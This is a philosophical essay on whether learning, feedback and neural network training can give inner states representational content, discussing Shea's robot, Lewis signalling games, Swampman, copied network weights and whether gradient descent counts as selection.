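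Human design might take evolution's place in giving a learning mechanism its function. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that strengthens connections between signals that occur together, so that it will anticipate whatever regularities it meets. Millikan holds that human purposes, and the things people make in accordance with them, can have derived functions. On this view, the robot's learning mechanism would have a function, and the connections it forms would inherit functions from it. If the robot comes to connect the sound of a gate with the postman's arrival, the connection can be for anticipating the postman, even if the engineer never thought about gates or postmen. Capraru proposes a single analysis for functions that come from evolution and from human intention, which would also allow for designed functions.

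However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original content can't rest on designers' intentions, because intentions already have content. This isn't circular if evolution already explains how the engineer's intentions get their content, but the robot's states would then get their content partly from the engineer's. They would still differ from the blue ink on a map, because the engineer decided only what the learning mechanism was for, and nobody decided that this connection would stand for the postman. For AI systems, much would depend on what their designers chose a training method to do, since a mechanism can pass on only the functions it has.

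## Learning from feedback as a source of function in its own right

A learning mechanism that arose by chance has no function to pass on to its products. On Nicholas Shea's theory, such a learner can still acquire functions if feedback has shaped what it does. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) applies the theory to states such as those that guide a reaching hand. He sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness, so even if the theory succeeds, it does not yet explain how someone can think about democracy.

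Shea starts from what a whole system achieves, not from its parts. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if the system produces it robustly and something has stabilised it. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions that affect its success. For example, a squirrel after the nuts in a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, recovers when the wind unbalances it, and gets past the collar meant to keep squirrels off. By contrast, a ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere inside it, but Shea does not count this outcome as robust because the ball shakes in the same way whatever happens around it.

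An outcome is stabilised if at least one of these is true:

1. Producing it contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind.
2. Producing it contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
3. The system is an organism, and producing the outcome helped to keep it alive.

In most animals these three processes occur together. When a mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden, the food keeps it alive and rewards it for returning, and the same habit helped its ancestors breed. But Shea holds that any one of the three is enough. He also allows intentional design to take the place of stabilisation, though not as a source of original content.

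On Shea's account, a system's task function only partly determines what its inner states represent. Roughly, a state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain how the system performs its task function. Shea requires much less of the correlation than Dretske did. The condition only has to be more likely or less likely when the state is present, for a reason that holds wherever the system operates.

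### A robot that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple robot that moves along a line. One register, r, tracks the robot's position, and another, t, holds a fixed value. The robot subtracts one from the other and uses the difference to drive its wheels:

δ = t − r.

If t is 7 and the robot is at 4, δ is 3 and the robot rolls forward. If the robot is at 9, δ is −2 and it rolls back. It stops at 7 wherever it starts, and it returns there if someone pushes it away.

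So far, nothing makes 7 the right place to stop. If a jolt changed t to 5, the robot would go to 5 just as reliably, and it would be arbitrary to call this a failure. Shea therefore adds a charger at 7 and a simple way of learning. Every so often t changes at random, and the robot moves to the new value. When t eventually becomes 7, the robot reaches the charger, and recharging fixes t there. The robot now keeps going to 7 because going there led to a recharge, so reaching the charger has become its task function. If noise later makes r read 7 when the robot is at 6, the robot stops short of the charger, and r has misrepresented the robot's position.

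The robot example works even if t has only ever had one value. Suppose t was 7 from the start and the robot recharged before t changed. No other value competed with 7, and nothing copied it. The robot still goes to 7 today because going there earlier led to a recharge, and that is all Shea's definition requires of learning. When t has had several successive values, one could say that they are variants and that recharging selected one of them. Garson might well say this, since he counts some kinds of retention as selection, but the single-value case has no other variants to select from.

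Shea's theory helps with the case of the rat whose brain strengthens one connection after a reward and leaves the others unchanged. Garson's theory had trouble giving that connection a new function because no competing connection lost out. On Shea's theory, the rat's tendency to bite red things has the function of getting food because getting food is why the tendency persists, so we can identify the function without first finding a population of synapses.

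However, the theory does not cover all learning. Shea thinks that before a conditioned association affects behaviour, its only function is the very unspecific one evolution gave it, which is to track something useful that correlates with a pattern in the animal's input. The association can get a more specific function once it guides behaviour and feedback stabilises that behaviour. Someone who copies another person without reward has not learned from feedback either, though cultural evolution may have stabilised what they copy.

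Shea does not require the feedback to be good for the learner. In one of his examples, a person learns to press a certain key when a certain picture appears because this earns points they can exchange for money. The points explain why the person presses the key, and why points are rewarding is a further question. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its own brain also acquires a new task function, even though pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or breed. This is close to what Garson and Papineau wanted to say about addiction. Shea adds that content explains behaviour less well in cases like this, where learning, survival and evolution do not all support the same behaviour, but he still regards the content as genuine.

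He accepts that the inner states of an accidental duplicate of an animal would have no content at first, but thinks they would soon acquire some through learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, infer that language models need not have an evolutionary history to represent things.

### Traits that never had rivals

Among theorists of evolution, Buller (1998) also defends the idea that functions do not require competition. *Etiological Theories of Function* distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the view that functions depend on history. The strong version, the selected-effects theory, requires that selection favoured a trait over alternatives. The weak version, which Buller prefers, requires only that the trait is hereditary and that it contributed to the ancestors' fitness, and so to its own reproduction.

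Suppose an inherited trait helps to produce sperm and eggs, and by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative. Selection never favoured the trait over anything, so on the strong version it has no function. But it helped every ancestor to reproduce, which is part of why it still exists, so Buller seems right that it has a function. He suspects that there are real cases, because field studies have found selection for many traits of form but for few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because physiological and biochemical traits vary less.

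Buller agrees with Sober, against Neander, that selection doesn't help to explain why an individual has a trait. He thinks heredity and the trait's past contribution are enough to explain it. Even if Neander is right about complex traits, her argument doesn't show that a trait without rivals lacks a function.

Buller's theory is about heredity and does not apply directly to learning, but the robot whose first value was correct closely resembles the trait that never had a rival. In each case, a past effect explains why something continues, even though it did not displace any alternative.

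Buller does require that the trait could have varied. A flying fish needs to return to the water to survive, and its weight brings it down. But no gene could make a fish weightless, so having weight is not hereditary in Buller's sense and has no function. Having a particular weight might have a function if it affects how long the fish can glide. The robot would meet a similar requirement, since t could have had another value.

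### Whether the theory gives functions to too many things

If functions don't require competition, things that merely keep themselves going are harder to exclude from having them. Shea discusses two standard examples. A small rock in a stream stays where it is because it holds a larger rock in place above it. A gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. In both cases an effect helps to explain why the thing is still there, but poisoning people is not the hose's function.

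Buller can exclude both examples because he attributes functions only to parts of systems that undergo natural selection. Someone who thinks learning can create functions without evolution cannot give that reply.

Shea replies that no single formula will pick out the right cases, which is why his definition lists three processes. Keeping oneself going counts only for organisms, which continually rebuild themselves and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. The rock and the hose are not organisms, and they don't learn. (Strictly, the robot isn't an organism either. Shea says at one point that recharging could give it a function just by keeping it going, which does not fit his definition, but the version in which it learns avoids the problem.)

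Shea defends his list against the suspicion that he chose its items to get the answers he wanted. He argues that the three processes tend to occur together with robust behaviour and with inner states that track the world, and that there are reasons for this. Learning, for example, makes an animal better at getting what it needs when conditions change. We can therefore predict many things about a system from knowing that it belongs to this group, but very few from knowing only that it keeps itself going. This is a good reason for scientists to be interested in the group, but it is less clearly a reason to think that nothing outside the group can succeed or fail.

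The definition also relies on an unexplained notion of learning, which Shea takes from the behavioural sciences. People walk along a footpath because the grass there is flat, and their walking keeps it flat. Yet the path has not learned to be easy to walk on, plausibly because learning requires a system to change how it responds to its inputs as a result of what its earlier responses led to. The path, the rock and the hose do not respond to their inputs by doing one thing rather than another. The robot does respond to its position, and an earlier response led to the recharge that fixed t.

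This answer deals with the usual counterexamples, but it leaves open what can count as feedback. Suppose that bumping into a wall, rather than recharging, sets the value of t. The robot will then reliably go to the wall because it went there before, and by Shea's definition reaching the wall seems to be its function, even if its battery runs down there. Shea could accept this, as he does for the rat that stimulates its own brain. But then feedback can create a standard of success unrelated to what is good for the learner.

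### How two lanterns come to mean something

A simple mathematical model shows how feedback can give signals a meaning. It is a version of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to study how meaningful language might arise from signals that start out meaningless. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates it with a story from the American Revolution. A sexton sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea, and hangs out one lantern or two. The colonists see only the lanterns, and have never agreed on a code with the sexton. They prepare for an attack by land or by sea, and succeed if they prepare for the right one.

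The sexton has an urn for land and an urn for sea. Each contains a one-lantern ball and a two-lantern ball. The colonists have an urn for one lantern and an urn for two, each containing a land ball and a sea ball. In every round, the sexton draws from the urn for the attack he sees, and the colonists draw from the urn for the signal they see. Both do what their ball indicates and put it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If they fail, the urns stay as they are. So, for example:

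chance of two lanterns when the attack is by land = (two-lantern balls in the land urn) / (all balls in the land urn).

The first few rounds might go like this:

| Round | Attack | Lanterns | Colonists prepare for | Success | Land urn (one : two) | Sea urn (one : two) | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | sea | one | sea | yes | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.51 |
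| 2 | land | one | sea | no | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | land | two | land | yes | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | sea | one | sea | yes | 1 : 2 | 3 : 1 | 0.59 |

The table leaves out the colonists' urns because their numbers always match the sexton's. For example, the colonists' two-lantern urn has as many land balls as the sexton's land urn has two-lantern balls.

Suppose that the next attack after round 3 is by land. The sexton hangs two lanterns with probability 2/3, and the colonists then prepare for land with probability 2/3, so they succeed this way with probability 4/9. They also succeed if the sexton hangs one lantern and they prepare for land anyway, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total probability of success is 5/9, or about 0.56, and it is the same for an attack by sea. One lantern is coming to mean that the attack is by sea, but only because of how the early draws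 turned out.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that, with probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1. The players settle on one of the two perfect codes, each with probability 1/2. The proof assumes two states, two signals and two acts, and an independent fair coin flip that decides the state in each round. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind. If the urns start with other positive amounts, the players still settle on a perfect code, but one code may be more likely than the other.

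The proof uses a quantity that is zero when the lanterns carry no information about the attack. With each number of balls expressed as a fraction of all the sexton's balls, it is:

Q = (land, one lantern) × (sea, two lanterns) − (land, two lanterns) × (sea, one lantern).

The chance of success in the next round is then 1/2 + Q²/(2D), where D is the product of four fractions, namely the fractions of balls in the land urn, in the sea urn, of the one-lantern kind and of the two-lantern kind. The chance is therefore never below one half. Except at the two perfect codes, a round on average pushes Q further from zero. If Q is exactly zero, the random draws disturb it. Together, these two effects keep the players from settling on meaningless signals.

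This result holds only under certain conditions. If nine attacks in ten come by land, the colonists can succeed 90 per cent of the time by ignoring the lanterns and always preparing for a land attack, and simulations suggest that a receiver can learn to do this. Barrett (2006) found that with more than two states, the players can settle on an imperfect code, in which one signal covers several states. This is more likely when some states are more probable than others, and learning rules that also penalise failure can make it less likely. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, later proved that for any number of states and signals the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the resulting code may contain synonyms or use one signal for several states.

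Copying does not seem to be what gives the lanterns their meaning. A successful ball gains a copy, which makes the other kind of ball less likely to come up. This might look like selection, but the balls only represent probabilities. Each player could instead have a set of dials that turn slightly after every success, by just enough to give the same probabilities. The lanterns would then come to mean the same as before without any copying.

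### What the urns leave open

After many rounds, the sexton will still occasionally draw a two-lantern ball when the British are coming by sea. If the colonists then prepare for an attack by land, it is natural to say that the signal was false. The failure in round 2 is different, because there was hardly a code yet for the signal to violate. The model has no round at which failures become false signals. Fodor objected to the same sort of vagueness in Dretske's learning period. Shea can say that stabilisation comes in degrees, but then it is unclear how much a signal needs before it can be false.

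It is also unclear whether two lanterns come to mean that the British are coming by land or that the colonists should prepare for a land attack. Preparing for a land attack is the right response exactly when the British are coming by land, so the rewards do not distinguish between the two meanings.

A more basic limitation is that the model's designer decides what counts as success. If the designer changed the rule so that the players added balls only when the colonists prepared for the wrong attack, the lanterns would still come to correlate perfectly with the attacks, but the colonists would reliably prepare for the wrong one. Nothing in the urns would make this a failure. Shea says that in models of this kind the payoffs determine which correlations matter. Reinforcement therefore explains how a signal comes to stand for one state rather than another, but it presupposes a standard of success.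 In animals, evolution has largely determined what is rewarding. For a learner that did not evolve, the standard would have to come from a designer or from whatever happens to change its dispositions, as with the robot and the wall.

### Where a learner's corrections are heading

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Cameron Buckner (2022) tries to find the standard in the learner's own ability to correct itself. He considers learners that predict their next input and change when the prediction fails. He avoids relying on learners that get the right answer from a teacher, because the teacher would then be doing what the theory is meant to explain. One example is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The model is a network with fewer units in its middle layer than in its input, so it cannot store every pattern separately. It has to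 group patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things.

Suppose such a learner takes a plastic decoy for a duck. Because of what it has learned about ducks, it expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it may start to give more weight to quacking and less to floating on water. Changes that reduce its errors tend to last, so over time it gets better at recognising ducks. Buckner defines a state's content as whatever property the state is likely to indicate better if properly functioning error correction changes it in its present environment.

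When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so her concept had never applied only to cats. Buckner says that it was nevertheless about cats, because she was learning to apply it only to them. A frog that would never learn to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind, though it may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution.

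Buckner also applies the theory to an experiment he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. They first trained ravens to find hidden food through a peephole and then steal it. Later, a raven hid food while a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played sounds of another raven. It behaved much as it did when another raven could see it, although there was no other bird's gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing, not just gaze direction, and that they did so even before they learned about peepholes. The experiment is good evidence that ravens can extend what they know to a new cue, but weaker evidence that content depends on where learning is heading. On a theory based on history, the ravens' state could also be about seeing, because being seen is what had made them lose food in the past.

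One of Shea's two general objections to functions that depend on the future is that future effects cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. This has little force against Buckner, because the likely course of learning depends on how the learner is already disposed to change, and present dispositions can explain present behaviour. Buckner also points out that the learner detects its errors by comparing its current predictions with its current input, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

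The other objection is that too much depends on circumstances. A child's rough concept of cats may develop into a concept of cats in one place, but into a concept of tigers in a place with many tigers and no cats. Buckner accepts that the environment matters and that a concept midway between the two might split. But then moving house could change what the child is thinking about before she has learned anything in her new home.

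Dretske's jay raises a related problem because it avoids every butterfly that looks like the one that made it sick, so it never finds out that some of them are harmless. Buckner can ask how the jay's inner state would change if it ate a harmless one, but the jay's own learning makes that meal unlikely, whereas the meal that made it sick actually happened.

Buckner's theory explains contents by a learner's present dispositions and surroundings, but it still relies on history. He builds these contents out of simpler ones, such as those of states that respond to feathers or quacking, and he traces the simpler ones to evolution, development and conditioning. Perhaps he could do without the simpler contents. A network can compare a predicted pattern of activity with an actual one even if neither pattern is about anything, and the direction in which the network then changes might be enough to give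 the whole state a content. Two identical learners in the same place would then have the same contents, whatever their pasts, which might seem an advantage.

The requirement that error correction function properly is harder to drop. Suppose a brain injury changes how a child learns, so that her concept of cats is now on its way to covering both cats and tigers. Without the requirement, the injury has changed what her concept is about, and she is right to call a tiger a cat. Keeping the requirement lets Buckner say that her learning has gone wrong, but he then needs an account of how it is supposed to work. If evolution determines that, his theory depends on selection after all. If earlier feedback determines it, as Shea's theory might allow, Buckner's theory still depends on the child's past.

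## Beings without a history that begin to learn

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices any difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all. He did think that an accidental creature could come to have thoughts, but Swampman would first need time to build up a history of dealings with the things around him.

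Many critics of teleosemantics find it obvious that Swampman has beliefs and desires, since he acts just as Davidson would, and they reject any theory that implies he has none.

As Millikan points out in *On Swampkinds* (1996), Swampman lacks both ancestors and past experience. Davidson was concerned with the missing experience, while Millikan, who had described a similar accidental double in 1984, was more concerned with the missing ancestors. If Swampman thinks from the first moment, content needs no history, and theories that appeal to learning are as mistaken as those that appeal to evolution. But someone might be unsure about the first moment and sure only that Swampman has thoughts after a year in Davidson's house, and that judgement would count against Millikan's theory but not against Dretske's or Shea's.

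### When Swampman starts to learn

Suppose Swampman climbs out of the swamp hungry. Davidson liked blackberries, so Swampman reaches for some, eats them and feels better. Then he finds two kinds of berry that Davidson never saw, one white and one yellow. He tries both. The white berries are good and the yellow ones taste foul, so from then on he picks the white ones. He now has a working habit he started with and a new one he learned.

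On Dretske's theory, Swampman's new habit of picking white berries is enough to give a state in his brain content. The state occurred when white berries were in front of him, and his brain changed so that the state now makes him pick them. His brain changed because of what the state indicated, and his lack of ancestors makes no difference. But the lightning gave him his blackberry habit before he had eaten anything, so what the state behind that habit indicated does not explain it. Strictly applied, Dretske's theory implies that Swampman has beliefs about the unfamiliar white berries before he has any about blackberries. This order is odd, and Dretske could avoid it only by letting a state acquire a function when its successes explain why an existing habit persists.

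Garson and Papineau's theory gives a similar result, provided that the white-berry synapse lasted at the expense of the yellow-berry one. Davidson's brain got its adult wiring partly through such competition, but Swampman's synapses took no part in it. Any functions they have must therefore come from competition after the lightning strike.

Millikan denies that either habit gives Swampman content, however long he lives. In her view, experience helps determine what a person's concepts refer to, but evolution determines how experience does this. Nothing in Swampman's head is an adaptation for forming concepts or fixing beliefs, so there is no correct or incorrect way for him to use his brain. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, that is as much its function as thinking is. Karen Neander agreed that such a creature can at best "replica-learn", and so acquire only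 replicas of beliefs.

A blow to the head could also have made Swampman prefer white berries, so Millikan's point raises the question of why the actual change counts as learning rather than damage. Dretske can answer that what a brain state indicated explains the actual change but wouldn't explain one caused by a blow. This distinguishes learning from damage, but not learning well from learning badly. Suppose the white berries are a slow poison. If an ordinary person came to like them, we could say that their sense of taste had failed at what it evolved to do. We can't say this about Swampman, so his state may mean only that something tasty is there, whereas Davidson's would have meant that food is there.

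Shea counts both habits as having task functions. A good meal can strengthen a connection that already exists, and it also helps to keep Swampman alive, which is enough for a task function. Shea imagines two monkeys created by lightning. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At first neither is right or wrong. After they have spent some time among grapes, the grapes that the first monkey got have helped to sustain it and its habit, while nothing comparable has happened to the second.

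Shea thinks a being without a history acquires content one ability at a time, after "a short period of interaction", though he doesn't say exactly how long. He compares content to memory and friendship, which a newly made person would also lack at first but soon acquire. But his theory covers only simple states, and he allows that Swampman's conscious states and thoughts might have content from the first moment. Landau and Keren leave out this restriction when they report that, for Shea, a new Swampman has no settled content.

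Shea holds that the simple states do not have meaning from the start. His reason is the one he gives in the case of the robot and its charger, that a behaviour cannot count as right or wrong until its results have helped to keep it in place.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that content can arrive faster still. Suppose a man is about to wave away a fly when his double appears nearby and begins the same movement. If there is also a fly near the double, the double keeps waving and follows it with his eyes, and if there isn't, he soon stops. Lalor thinks that this feedback helps to explain why the structures behind the movement persist, and that the double's state is therefore about the fly within moments. On this view, the double would acquire other contents just as quickly when he encountered other things. However, it is doubtful that the feedback explains enough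 by then. The fly explains why the arm keeps moving, but the connection that moves the arm would still exist a second later even if there were no fly.

### Whether the first impression counts as evidence

The critics' argument relies on how natural it is to say that Swampman thinks. Lalor gives a reason to be cautious about such impressions. Suppose a man is having a heart attack when his double appears, with the same clot in the same artery. The man's heart is failing at its function, which is to pump blood. Nothing in the double's past gives his heart that function, yet we are inclined to say that it is failing too. We say this because we compare him with ordinary people, which may also be why he seems to think.

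Millikan argues that comparing Swampman with humans has no scientific basis. She defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by examining a few. Humans are a real kind because they inherited copies of genes from common ancestors and similar selection pressures have kept them alike. Davidson and Swampman form another, very small kind because they share the same inner structure. But no single reason explains why Swampman resembles everyone else. We can infer from people in general that Davidson salivates, and from Davidson that Swampman does, but the two inferences have different grounds. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not apply to Swampman. Neander appeals more simply to biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, though Millikan thinks Neander's argument still has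 to show why that definition matters.

Shea replies that people belong to several kinds at once. They are physical objects as well as humans, and Swampman would fall off a cliff just as they would. Millikan therefore has to explain why content depends on ancestry rather than on present structure. This seems right, since her argument shows that Swampman isn't human but doesn't show whether he thinks.

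Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what representation turns out to be in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water turns out to be. An imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O is no objection to chemistry, and he thinks Swampman, who is also imaginary, is no objection to teleosemantics. In 2001 he conceded that if many such creatures actually existed, they would be evidence against the theory.

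In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) argues that creatures without the relevant selection history must have existed, because representation began at some point in evolution. The first animal with a useful inner signal had no history of selection for that signal, though its offspring did. The same is true of the first animal that could be conditioned. On standard teleosemantics, only the offspring represented anything. Defenders of the theory can accept this result, but they can no longer dismiss it as fiction.

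Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water. Being H2O and being the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth both go along with being water, but only the first is a good candidate for what water is, because it explains how water behaves. A history of selection does not explain a creature's present behaviour in that way, because Swampman has no such history and still behaves just like Davidson.

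Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, responds that what makes something a kind has to explain why its features regularly occur together, but need not explain why each member has them. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each separately to catch insects in flight. Similarly, representational systems in many animals recognise a thing under varying conditions, build intermediate representations, and improve through conditioning. These systems evolved separately under similar pressures, so Papineau identifies representation with having that sort of history. In 2001 he had left open whether swampmen would be believers in a world with many of them, but he now says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

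This is a good answer to Schulte, but it leaves Papineau's view of learning unclear. He says that a system represents if and only if natural selection has shaped it to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances, which would mean that Swampman could never represent anything. Yet earlier in the same paper he allows that selection among neurons is arguably an independent source of functions, which would mean that Swampman could represent things once he had learned by trial and error.

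His argument also concerns only animals, but artificial networks have some of the same features. For example, Landau and Keren describe image classifiers whose early layers detect edges and whose later layers respond to parts of objects. If such networks belong to the same kind as animals' representational systems, natural selection can't explain the pattern across all of them. The explanation would have to be something that evolution and training share, and an obvious candidate is that past results shaped the system.

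### Theories that do without history

Other philosophers still appeal to functions but try to explain them without history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to the states that directly guide actions such as picking up a cup. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing's function is whatever a regulating process corrects it towards, as the body corrects its own temperature. On either view, Swampman's states could have content as soon as he exists.

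Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, objects that Schroeder's and Nanay's theories both make content depend on what part of the brain would do under certain conditions. If these are the conditions the creature is actually in, its states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a visual state is about something only if the brain would change the state when it failed to match the world. The brain couldn't do this in a pitch-dark room, so a person hallucinating there would represent nothing. On Nanay's theory, an animal in an enclosure where nothing it does affects its fitness would lose the states that guide its actions, though it plainly still acts.

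The alternative is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is soluble because it would dissolve in water if the film were not there. But for an eye or a brain, standard conditions seem to be those in which everything works as designed, and Hundertmark argues that what something is designed to do depends on its history. He thinks the most promising way around this is to tie content to what states of a given type do, rather than to what a particular state would do, but he doubts that this would give Swampman content.

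Millikan makes a related argument about Swampman's tendency to respond to things. Swampman would recognise Davidson's wife at the door, but not in a clever enough disguise, and at Disneyland he might take a mechanical rabbit for a real one. To say what his states are about, we have to decide which of these situations count. For an ordinary person, that depends on how the person learned. Millikan can tell a viola from a violin by sight at close range but not from thirty feet away, because she trained her eye only under some conditions. A newly made Swampman has no such training to settle which situations count.

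If these arguments succeed, they show that content needs a history, but not that it needs ancestors. After a year, Swampman too would have learned to recognise certain things under certain conditions, and those could perhaps serve as the standard conditions for him. Millikan would disagree, since she doesn't think an average of a learner's past circumstances is enough. But Hundertmark's argument gives no reason to prefer Millikan's theory to Shea's.

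### Two networks with the same weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Suppose a company trains a network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs. A random number generator happens to produce the same weights for a second network, and a technician copies the trained network's weights onto a new machine to make a third. All three sort mushrooms equally well. Assume for the sake of argument that the trained network's states have content. The verdicts below on the other two are inferences from the theories, not conclusions that their proponents have drawn.

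The network with random weights is like Swampman, except that it may never learn anything. If its weights stay fixed, neither Dretske nor Garson and Papineau can attribute content to its states, no matter how many mushrooms it sorts correctly. Shea can't appeal to its survival, because he counts survival only for organisms, but he accepts that people can give an existing system a function by using it. If someone finds the network and uses it to sort mushrooms, its states may come to be about mushrooms, but their content would derive from the user's purposes.

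Now suppose that people correct the random network's answers and a training procedure adjusts its weights. On Shea's theory, the network's states gain content once this feedback helps to explain why it gives the answers it does. On Dretske's theory, a state gains content if its connections form because of what it indicated. For Garson and Papineau, whether the states gain content depends on whether adjusting weights involves the right kind of competition. On Millikan's theory, Swampman's states have no content, but the trained network's states could. Its initial weights arose by chance, but engineers built the training procedure for a purpose, so the states it produces could have derived functions.

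The copied network is different because its weights are not accidental. It has them because training gave them to the original, and if the original's weights had been different, the copy's would have been too. Papineau, following Millikan, notes that copies of *Moby Dick* resemble one another because they all come from the same original, and he thinks common descent unites a species in a similar way. On Millikan's theory, the copied network could therefore inherit functions from the original, much as a child's heart inherits its function from the parents' hearts. Garson and Papineau could agree, provided the company copied the network because of what it did.

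Dretske's theory fits the copy less easily, because he wanted an individual's own learning to explain what it does. If the copy is a new individual, it resembles the moth that dives when it hears a bat, though it never learned to. Its states might be about mushrooms, but their content would not explain its behaviour in the way Dretske wanted. If the copy is the same individual on another machine, this problem does not arise. Shea's theory raises a similar question about what counts as one system, but the outcomes of the original's training still explain the copy's behaviour in the way he requires.

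The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that someone who prefers a historical theory can mostly accept that Swampman has no thoughts that refer to anything, because a case that depends on a thermodynamic miracle doesn't seem important for AI safety. The random network also depends on a miracle, but the copied network doesn't, since companies routinely run the same trained weights on many machines. It would be strange if a network's states lost their content every time someone moved the file.

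Landau and Keren hope that mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's components work together, can help clarify what the network's states represent. But researchers using it would find identical workings in the random network and the copied one. If content depends on history, they also need to know where the weights came from.

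## Whether training a neural network is a form of selection

Developers usually set a network's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all of them slightly in the direction that most reduces the network's error. If this is a kind of selection, a trained network's inner states can have functions under the selected-effects theory, much as hearts do. If it isn't, their functions would have to come from feedback alone, as Shea thinks they can, or from the purpose of the training procedure, as Millikan's account allows.

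### Gradient descent and the replicator equation

The error is a number that measures how far a network's answers are from the right ones. Its gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, which gives how steeply the error would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. At each step of training:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w. It should output 6 when the input is 2, and the error is the square of the difference between its output and 6, (2w − 6)². The gradient is 8w − 24. If w starts at 1, the gradient is −16, so increasing w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight increases by 0.8 to 1.8. The next step takes it to 2.28, and after that it approaches 3. At 3 the output is correct, the gradient is zero, and the weight stops changing. A large language model has billions of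 weights, and each step changes all of them by the same rule.

Evolutionary theorists often describe selection with the replicator equation. In the form that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use, it is:

rate of change of a variant's share = its share × (its success − the average success).

If dark moths leave more offspring than the average moth, their share of the population grows. It grows faster when their advantage is bigger and when there are more dark moths to breed. The equation covers only the spread and decline of existing variants, so a variant with a share of zero stays at zero until a mutation produces it.

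Gradient descent has no obvious population. When the weight goes from 1 to 1.8, the same weight changes value, as a girl of four turns five, rather than one variant replacing another. There are no real variants either, because the training program calculates the effect of a small change to each weight without trying any of the changes. This leaves no failed networks for successful ones to replace.

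Each set of weights resembles the one before it, is partly caused by it, and would have been different if the earlier weights had been different. This meets Kingsbury's three conditions for copying. But anything that lasts while slowly changing also meets them, and she offered them only as necessary conditions.

It is harder to judge whether the weights compete. One weight can grow without another shrinking, but each weight's growth can leave less error for the other to correct. Suppose the network has a second weight, v, for a second input that is always 1 when the first is 2, so that the network's answer is 2w + v. If both weights start at zero, w ends at 2.4 and v at 1.2, whereas w would have reached 3 without v. One could call the remaining error a common resource, and the weights would then come close to meeting Garson's revised definition of a population. Yet it would be odd if w owed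 its function to the presence of v, since w helps to produce the right answer either way.

Gradient descent most resembles evolution in how it accumulates changes. Each step starts where the last one ended, so many small steps can build something that no single step could. By contrast, waves sort the rocks on a beach only once, and the competition between neurons for a muscle fibre usually ends when one of them wins. In this respect, training is closer to natural selection than some of the cases that Garson and Papineau count as selection.

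### Whether it matters that the changes are directed

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training "a form of artificial selection" because weights that reduce the error are more likely to stay. The crucial difference from natural selection, in their view, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers error. But they don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics, since both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

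A mathematical result supports them up to a point. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a network that changes by blind trial. At each step, a program adds a small random number to every weight and measures the error again. It always keeps a change that doesn't raise the error. It sometimes keeps one that does, though less often the more the error rises, and otherwise it restores the old weights. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves plain gradient descent, with:

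step size = β × σ² / 2.

Here σ² is the variance of the mutations, and β measures how strictly the program rejects changes for the worse. If it rejects all of them, the weights still move opposite to the gradient on average, but the length of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The correspondence is exact only in the limit of small mutations, but it also appeared in simulations with larger ones, in both shallow and deep networks.

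Random changes and directed ones can therefore lead a network along much the same path. If two networks reached the same weights in these two ways, it would be strange to say that only the randomly mutated one had inner states with functions. But the result covers only a very simple form of evolution, in which a single network's latest mutation is either kept or discarded. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks or mutations that change a network's layout, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. These schemes look most like natural evolution.

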